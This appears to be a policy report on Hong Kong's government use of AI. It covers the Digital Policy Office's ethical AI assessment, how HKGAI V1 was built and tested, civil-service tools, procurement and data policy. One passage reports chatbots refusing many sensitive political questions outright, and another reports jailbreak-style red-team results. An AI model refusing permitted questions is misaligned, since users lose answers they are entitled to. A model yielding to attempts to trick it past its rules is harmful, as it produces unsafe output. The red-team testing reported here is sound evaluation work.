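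Cheung lists AI job matching for job seekers and employers among the departments' AI applications. To illustrate an assessment with an invented design, suppose a government service compares people's work histories with vacancies across Hong Kong and scores how well each person suits each job. Employers see a ranked list and decide whom to interview.

| Question | Likely answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
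| a. Public scrutiny | Possibly | Jobs and personal data are both sensitive subjects |
| b. New social domain | Probably no | Assuming that private job sites in Hong Kong already use similar tools |
| c. Autonomy, environment and effects | No | Employers make the decisions, and a job website is a fairly confined environment |
| d. Sensitive personal data | Depends | Yes if profiles include a disability or ethnic origin |
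| e. Complex decisions | Probably yes | The score combines many variables; a simple filter by district and salary would be a no |
| f. Monitoring | Depends | Yes if the service tracks which vacancies people open |
| g. Scoring individuals | Yes | The service scores each person's suitability for work |
| h. Large-scale or combined data | Yes | It covers the whole city and combines several sets of records |

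Question g alone makes the project high-risk, so the IT board or CIO would have to endorse the assessment before work began.

The later questions would be harder to answer. Under question 9, the team has to define fairness. It might want equally qualified women and men to appear near the top of the list equally often, and also want the score to predict accurately whom employers will hire. If employers have favoured men in the past, an accurate prediction will reproduce that preference, and the team will have to choose between its two aims. Under question 20, the team has to consider how well the model performs for different groups, and under question 45, whether the system could discriminate.

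The framework covers people like the job seeker more clearly than the Guideline does. The DPO tells teams to identify everyone a system affects, including members of the public affected indirectly. Question 25 asks whether people who feel the system has assessed them unfairly have any recourse, and question 53 asks whether users can challenge a decision. A team could answer "no" to both and still proceed, but it would have to put those answers in writing.

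### Two meanings of "high risk"

The Guideline puts recruitment tools in its limited-risk tier, so this service would get different ratings under the DPO's two documents. This is partly because the gating questions are used to decide who must approve a project, and the Guideline's tiers to decide which safeguards it needs. A department could follow both by getting the IT board's endorsement and then providing the limited-risk tier's opt-out and annual audit.

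The shared "high-risk" label is still confusing. A department that had declared its job-matching service high-risk could reasonably think it needed the Guideline's high-risk safeguards, such as a conformity assessment. Version 2.0 lists the Guideline among its references, but the gating questions do not use the Guideline's tiers.

The mismatch found with recruitment also occurs with spam filters. The Guideline gives them as an example of low risk, but a filter for the whole government's email would process personal data on a large scale, which would make it high-risk under question h.

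### How well the design works

The assessment relies on written answers. The Digital Policy Office's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence Framework Quick Reference Guide* (2024) describes the template as a Word document with sections for "qualitative answers", and version 2.0 keeps this approach. Written answers suit questions such as fairness, where a single score would hide which definition the team chose. But without a threshold, two teams can complete the form correctly and still disagree about whether the same weakness is acceptable or serious.

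Self-assessment has a similar trade-off, because the people building a system know the most about it but also have the most reason to want it approved. Outside scrutiny could correct for this, but the Framework makes nearly all of it optional. The DPO recommends an Ethical AI Committee for large, high-profile projects that could do serious harm, such as some in health care or credit scoring, but does not require one. It asks organisations to "consider" independent auditors and to contact the Privacy Commissioner "as appropriate". Under the Framework, a department could therefore take a high-risk project from proposal to operation without any outside review.

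The definition of AI is also dated. The DPO defines it as analysis that draws on massive data sets "to find correlations and make predictions". A broader description later in the document includes chatbots, in the same category as self-driving vehicles, but much of the questionnaire is written for organisations that train their own predictive models. Question 19 asks whether the training data represents different social groups and gives advice on dividing the data between training and testing. A department that rents a large language model usually cannot answer the question, and the advice does not apply.

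Under Question 16, a department that lacks information from a supplier can accept the risk case by case, perhaps by using the model only for lower-risk work. None of the 58 questions covers how often a system invents facts, which is among the first things to check in a chatbot, so a team building one also needs the Guideline.

### Evidence of compliance

As of July 2026, the Digital Policy Office's web page for the Framework had no completed assessments, compliance figures or audit findings. It did not show how many projects had gone through the process, how many were high-risk or whether a "no-go" decision had ever stopped one. Departments that follow the procedure will have copies of the assessment from each review, but the procedure does not require them to publish any. Without those records, outsiders cannot tell whether the questionnaire changes projects or only documents decisions that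 departments have already made.

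## Government use of AI: procurement, the HKGAI V1 model and data policy

Hong Kong civil servants draft, translate and summarise documents with tools from HKGAI, the publicly funded centre that also drafted the Guideline. Departments get other AI products from commercial suppliers, with help from the DPO. The government also wants its data policy to make more data available to AI developers.

### How HKGAI adapted the model

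HKGAI launched HKGAI V1 in February 2025. *HKGAI-V1* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team built it from a model by the mainland company DeepSeek, retraining all 685 billion parameters, the numerical settings that determine the model's output.

To adapt the model to local values, annotators in Hong Kong corrected answers to questions on values, mathematics, coding and science. HKGAI used their corrections to train a second model, HKValue-Aligner, to make similar corrections. It then ran HKValue-Aligner on more answers to produce many pairs, each with an original answer and a supposedly better one.

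The developers also trained a reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. The scores predict which of two answers a person would prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is about 73%. HKGAI then trained the main model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. The penalty helps keep the text coherent.

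The system can also search databases and use search engines such as Google and Bing to answer a question. It checks the question and the draft answer against safety rules before replying. The Standard's *Hong Kong unveils HKGAI V1* reported that, at the launch, the chatbot could answer questions about cinema schedules and the structure of government in Cantonese, Putonghua (Mandarin) and English.

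The result depends heavily on whose corrections HKGAI used. Han and colleagues do not give the number or background of the annotators. They acknowledge that the annotators may not represent the range of opinion in Hong Kong, and that DeepSeek's original training determined the model's core abilities and biases.

### Test results

HKGAI ran its own tests, with these main results (scores out of 100):

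| Test | Subject | HKGAI V1 | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 90.4 | DeepSeek-R1: 90.8 |
| AGI-Eval | Reasoning | 88.7 | DeepSeek-R1: 87.6 |
| Flames | Values, in Chinese | 68.1 | DeepSeek-R1: 30.1 |
| Beaver-zh-hk | Safety in Hong Kong's social and legal setting | 89.0 | DeepSeek-R1: 70.4 |
| HKMMLU | Knowledge of Hong Kong | 81.4 | DeepSeek-V3: 76.6; GPT-4o: 70.5 |
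| SafeLawBench | Safety questions based on law | 80.0 | DeepSeek-V3: 79.7; GPT-4o: 80.3 |

The adaptation seems to have added local knowledge without much loss of general ability. The best evidence is HKMMLU, a test on which HKGAI V1 beat a general-purpose DeepSeek model by almost five points. But HKGAI's director, Yike Guo, co-wrote the test. Its questions also come from publicly available material, according to *Measuring Hong Kong Massive Multi-Task Language Understanding* (2025), so the models may have seen some of them in training.

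Han and colleagues claim in one passage that HKGAI V1 has the highest average score on SafeLawBench, a legal benchmark, but GPT-4o scores slightly higher in their table.

HKGAI also checked whether the model replies in the language of the question. It always did for questions in written Chinese and English. For questions in spoken-style Cantonese, it did so 94.5% of the time with web search and 97.8% without. A "thinking" version did so only 81.1% of the time in Cantonese without search.

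None of these tests measures how accurately HKGAI V1 drafts, translates or summarises government documents, which is its main use in the civil service.

### Answers on political subjects

For a separate test, HKGAI wrote 300 sensitive questions and had people judge the answers. A "safe" answer had to be ethical and neutral and comply with both mainland and Hong Kong law. Answers that were controversial, risky or harmful were "unsafe".

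On sensitive Hong Kong issues, the judges rated 79% of HKGAI V1's answers safe, compared with 53% for Kimi, a mainland chatbot, and 10.7% for ChatGPT. HKGAI V1 gave more unsafe answers than Kimi (17% vs. 5%), but Kimi answered 42% of the questions with a stock refusal.

ChatGPT's 88.7% unsafe rate is hard to interpret because a true statement can be controversial, or legal in Hong Kong but illegal on the Mainland. The test therefore measures whether answers stay within the limits HKGAI set more than whether they are accurate.

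Another test used 100 questions on subjects such as social movements and freedom of expression. DeepSeek V3 refused 56% of them and HKGAI V1 refused 13%. With retrieval switched on, HKGAI V1 refused none, and HKGAI rated every answer factually accurate and unbiased. A perfect score on such disputed subjects is hard to accept without seeing the answers, which Han and colleagues do not reproduce. Outside testers could learn more by publishing their questions and marking accuracy separately from compliance with the law.

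HKGAI reported that when testers tried to trick the models into breaking their rules, HKGAI V1 gave unsafe answers 16.5% of the time, compared with 8% for ChatGPT and 6% for Kimi. Han and colleagues suggest that the local training may have created new weaknesses.

### From V1 to V3

HKGAI launched a newer model, HKGAI-V3, on 3 June 2026. It is based on DeepSeek V4 and can run on Chinese-made chips. Shen reported in *Hong Kong launches DeepSeek-based AI model designed to run on domestic chips* that HKGAI claimed a more than tenfold gain in compressing text for processing and an almost hundredfold increase in how long its agents can run without interruption. Guo said that one agent had worked for up to 28 hours on a research report.

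These claims are about efficiency and endurance. They do not show whether V3 is more accurate than V1, handles political questions differently or resists attacks better. V1's scores are a poor guide to how V3 would perform because V3 has a different base model.

### HKPilot and HKChat

The government began using HKPilot, HKGAI's document assistant, in mid-2024, before HKGAI V1 existed. One aim was to help HKGAI train and improve its model, according to *LCQ7*, the government's April 2025 reply to a legislator. The DPO coordinated the pilot's expansion and invited all bureaux and departments to nominate staff of different grades.

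The legislator Johnny Ng said that more than 70 departments were trying HKPilot. A few months later, Han and colleagues reported that about 20,000 officers across nearly all departments were using HKGAI's applications. Ng also asked what the pilot had saved. After most of a year, the DPO had no information on cost savings or efficiency gains.

The government's reply said that HKGAI was collecting feedback from staff, but did not say whether the centre could keep the documents they entered or train on them. Hosting is now more secure. Since July 2026, the government's private cloud has supported HKGAI's tools for writing, translation, meeting minutes and search, including for work with confidential material. The Hong Kong Government announced this in August in *Digital Policy Office leverages AI to enhance 1823 services*, which does not name the model behind the tools or give an error rate.

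HKGAI runs the public chatbot, HKChat. The Hong Kong Government announced that a charitable foundation and the property company Sino Group gave HKGAI HK$200 million for the chatbot in March 2025. HKChat had more than 720,000 users by May 2026, according to slides by the Digital Policy Office (2026). That is equivalent to almost one in ten residents, but the figure does not show how many people use HKChat regularly or how often its answers are wrong.

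In April 2025 the government said that HKGAI would test the cybersecurity and stability of HKChat's systems before launch and bring in outside experts for audits. It did not mention an audit of factual accuracy.

### HKGAI's double role

Sirui Han and Yike Guo are lead authors of the Guideline and also wrote the technical report on HKGAI V1. They therefore helped draft the duties of AI developers while building a model subject to those duties. The DPO also has two roles, publishing the Guideline and bringing HKGAI's tools into departments.

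This creates a conflict of interest. A developer that drafts guidance may favour duties it already meets and leave out costly ones. The DPO may also be reluctant to criticise a model that it has encouraged thousands of civil servants to use. The concern has grown as HKGAI has become more commercial. Shen reported in June 2026 that HKGAI wants to sell its products and export Chinese AI.

There are good reasons for the arrangement, though. Few organisations in Hong Kong have adapted a model of this size, and those that have know how such systems fail. The Guideline is also non-binding, so HKGAI cannot use it to keep competitors out. The text does not obviously favour developers either, since one passage makes them and service providers, rather than users, responsible for accuracy. The lack of enforcement does suit developers, but the government chose this.

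The main safeguard is that the Digital Policy Office (DPO), not HKGAI, made the final decision, as the DPO's *Policies, Laws, Guidelines and Technical Standards* confirms. Han and colleagues claim a larger role for HKGAI, writing that "we have already published a guideline" with government support. The DPO does not mention any rule on conflicts of interest in its account.

As part of their work on the next model, Han and colleagues also planned an independent ethics and oversight board with members from different parts of Hong Kong society. A more direct safeguard would be for someone outside HKGAI and the DPO to test the government's tools against the Guideline and publish the results.

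### The first 30 projects

HKGAI's tools are only part of the government's AI programme. The AI Efficacy Enhancement Team, which steers departments towards using AI, first met in October 2025. It planned to start with services that affect daily life and to phase in projects over six months, according to GovInsider's *Hong Kong’s Digital Policy Office on its mission*. In February 2026 the government set aside HK$100 million to promote AI across departments, China Daily (2026) reported.

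By August the team had arranged 30 projects in 13 departments, covering areas such as licensing, facility bookings, environmental hygiene and complaints. The Transport Department planned to use AI to read documents for online vehicle licence renewals, which would cut approval times from up to ten working days to one. According to 香港政府新聞網's *推動人工智能普及應用* (2026), Financial Secretary Paul Chan expected that service to start at the end of 2026 and tests of AI-controlled traffic lights to begin in early 2027.

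These dates cast doubt on how many of the projects are running. Cheung described the first 30 as in place in October, but the term 陳 reported, 已落實, can mean either "carried out" or "settled", and the second meaning fits the licensing timetable better. The number of projects also doesn't show how close the government is to its target of 100 administrative procedures in 2026, because one project may cover several procedures.

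The DPO has given more detail about 1823, the government hotline it manages, which handled over 7.5 million enquiries and complaints in 2025. In August it planned four AI tools for launch by the end of 2026:

- one that transcribes and summarises calls, to cut work after each call by 15%;
- one that extracts case details from emails, to cut manual data entry by 30%;
- one that picks out departments' replies needing priority, in a few hours instead of two days;
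- a dashboard that maps complaints about daily life so that district staff can follow them up.

The percentages are forecasts. To judge the tools, the DPO would also need to count their mistakes. Sorting emails within hours helps little if the tool misses urgent cases that staff would have caught.

### Rules for civil servants

According to the Social Welfare Department's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the DPO's AI Adoption Guide for bureaux and departments contains practical guidelines, a checklist of good practice and tips for writing prompts. The department's description mentions no list of approved or banned products.

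The government's Security Regulations are for internal reference, so outsiders cannot check exactly which kinds of information staff may enter into which tools. In September 2026 the Chief Executive, John Lee, said AI helped with nearly half of his work but the government must strictly limit the entry of sensitive data, 陳 reported.

Departments can avoid some of the risk by using tools that the government hosts. In *Key initiatives relating to Promoting AI use in public services under ITIB* (2025), the Innovation, Technology and Industry Bureau, which oversees the DPO, promised an "AI Tool Box" for data analysis, customer service and paperwork. The DPO also planned to pilot agents within government in the last quarter of 2026, limited to standardised, repetitive administrative tasks. Its guidance on agents is not due until 2027.

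### Procurement and supplier declarations

The Hong Kong Government told legislators in July 2026 that departments buy AI services directly from local, mainland or overseas suppliers. Records of how much text these services process are scattered across platforms, so it is hard to measure the government's total use of AI.

The DPO helps departments find products. Its AI Solution Catalogue lists off-the-shelf tools with low costs and short development times, including meeting summarisers and "digital human" customer service, according to Digital Policy Office slides (2025). Its Smart Government Innovation Lab introduces departments to local technology firms. In August 2026 the DPO brought in Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud and Huawei to present their work, the Hong Kong Government reported.

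In September 2026, Lee announced a plan for strict declarations confirming that any AI product the government buys meets official requirements. He did not specify those requirements or give a start date in the remarks that 香港政府新聞網 published. Lee added that if the declarations worked well, the government would share its experience in a more standardised form.

The plan could matter more than another guideline because, if a declaration formed part of a contract, the government could hold the supplier to it, even though suppliers have no general duty to follow the Guideline. A general promise to comply would add little, so a declaration should cover specifics such as the base model, test results, where the supplier processes data and whether it trains on that data.

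It is also unclear whether the plan would apply to HKGAI. Lee spoke of products that the government buys, but departments began using HKPilot through a pilot with a publicly funded centre. The government could settle this by requiring the same declaration for every AI tool its staff use, whether or not it pays for them.

### Open data and sharing between departments

The government set out its data plans in December 2023 in the Innovation, Technology and Industry Bureau's *Policy Statement on Facilitating Data Flow and Safeguarding Data Security*. Its 18 actions cover digital government, rules and laws, cybersecurity, infrastructure and cross-boundary data. Several led directly to the creation of the DPO, the commission that produced the Guideline, and a review of copyright and AI.

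Open data is the easiest source for developers to use. A 2018 policy requires departments to make their best efforts to release data free to the public. According to the Digital Policy Office (2024), by November 2024 the government offered more than 5,400 datasets and 2,300 APIs, which let software fetch data automatically. Developers can use this data to train forecasting models or give a chatbot current facts. It is less useful for teaching a language model to write, which takes large amounts of ordinary text.

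For HKGAI V1, Han and colleagues relied heavily on public datasets and a small new collection of local material, which they considered an incomplete picture of Hong Kong. For the next model, they hoped to work with government agencies, archives, legal bodies and healthcare providers, and to train on sensitive records without moving them from the institutions that hold them.

Government departments compiled catalogues of their data in 2025 to encourage sharing. They can share non-personal data for AI projects through a common analytics platform. Personal data moves through a separate system, the Consented Data Exchange Gateway, which lets residents authorise one department to use information held by another. In February 2026 the DPO was urging departments to use the gateway more, according to the Legislative Council's *基本工程儲備基金總目 710 電腦化計劃 分目 A007GX（整體撥款）* (2026).

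The gateway could supply facts to an AI service that handles a resident's application. It does not provide a general pool of training data, because Hong Kong's privacy law usually requires new consent before an organisation uses personal data for a different purpose.

The government has also approved nearly HK$1.4 billion in subsidies for use of the supercomputing centre at Cyberport, a government-owned technology park. The subsidised projects include local language models. The Innovation, Technology and Industry Bureau's *Work on Promoting Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem Development* (2026) forecasts that a new data centre site at Sandy Ridge will provide 36 times Hong Kong's current computing capacity by 2032.

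### Data from the Mainland

Mainland law restricts the export of personal information. In December 2023 the Hong Kong government and the Cyberspace Administration of China introduced a standard contract to simplify transfers between Hong Kong and the nine Guangdong cities in the Greater Bay Area. It began as a pilot for banking, credit checks and healthcare, and the DPO opened it to all sectors in November 2024.

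A Hong Kong hospital could use the contract to receive a patient's mainland records and analyse them with AI, if the purpose and consent allowed it. But the contract does not create a shared dataset or give developers a right to anyone's records. It also bars recipients from passing the data outside the Greater Bay Area, so the hospital could not send it to a model hosted overseas.

Slides by the Digital Policy Office (2026) include a more ambitious plan to bring mainland data to the Hong Kong part of the Loop, a technology park on the boundary with Shenzhen. In April 2026 the two governments signed another memorandum covering AI and cross-boundary data. The Digital Policy Office describes it as an agreement to cooperate and does not list any new datasets.

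### The copyright exception

Training a model usually involves copying large numbers of books, articles and images, which may infringe copyright. The 2023 policy statement promised a consultation on copyright and AI within a year. The Commerce and Economic Development Bureau held it from July to September 2024 and proposed a copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material. The exception would cover commercial and non-commercial use, with possible conditions such as lawful access to the works and an opt-out for copyright owners.

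In early 2025 the government said it intended to proceed with the proposed copyright exception, but developers cannot rely on it until an amendment to the Copyright Ordinance takes effect. Until then, they need permission or another legal basis to copy protected works. Even once in force, the exception would not give developers access to private archives or override privacy law.
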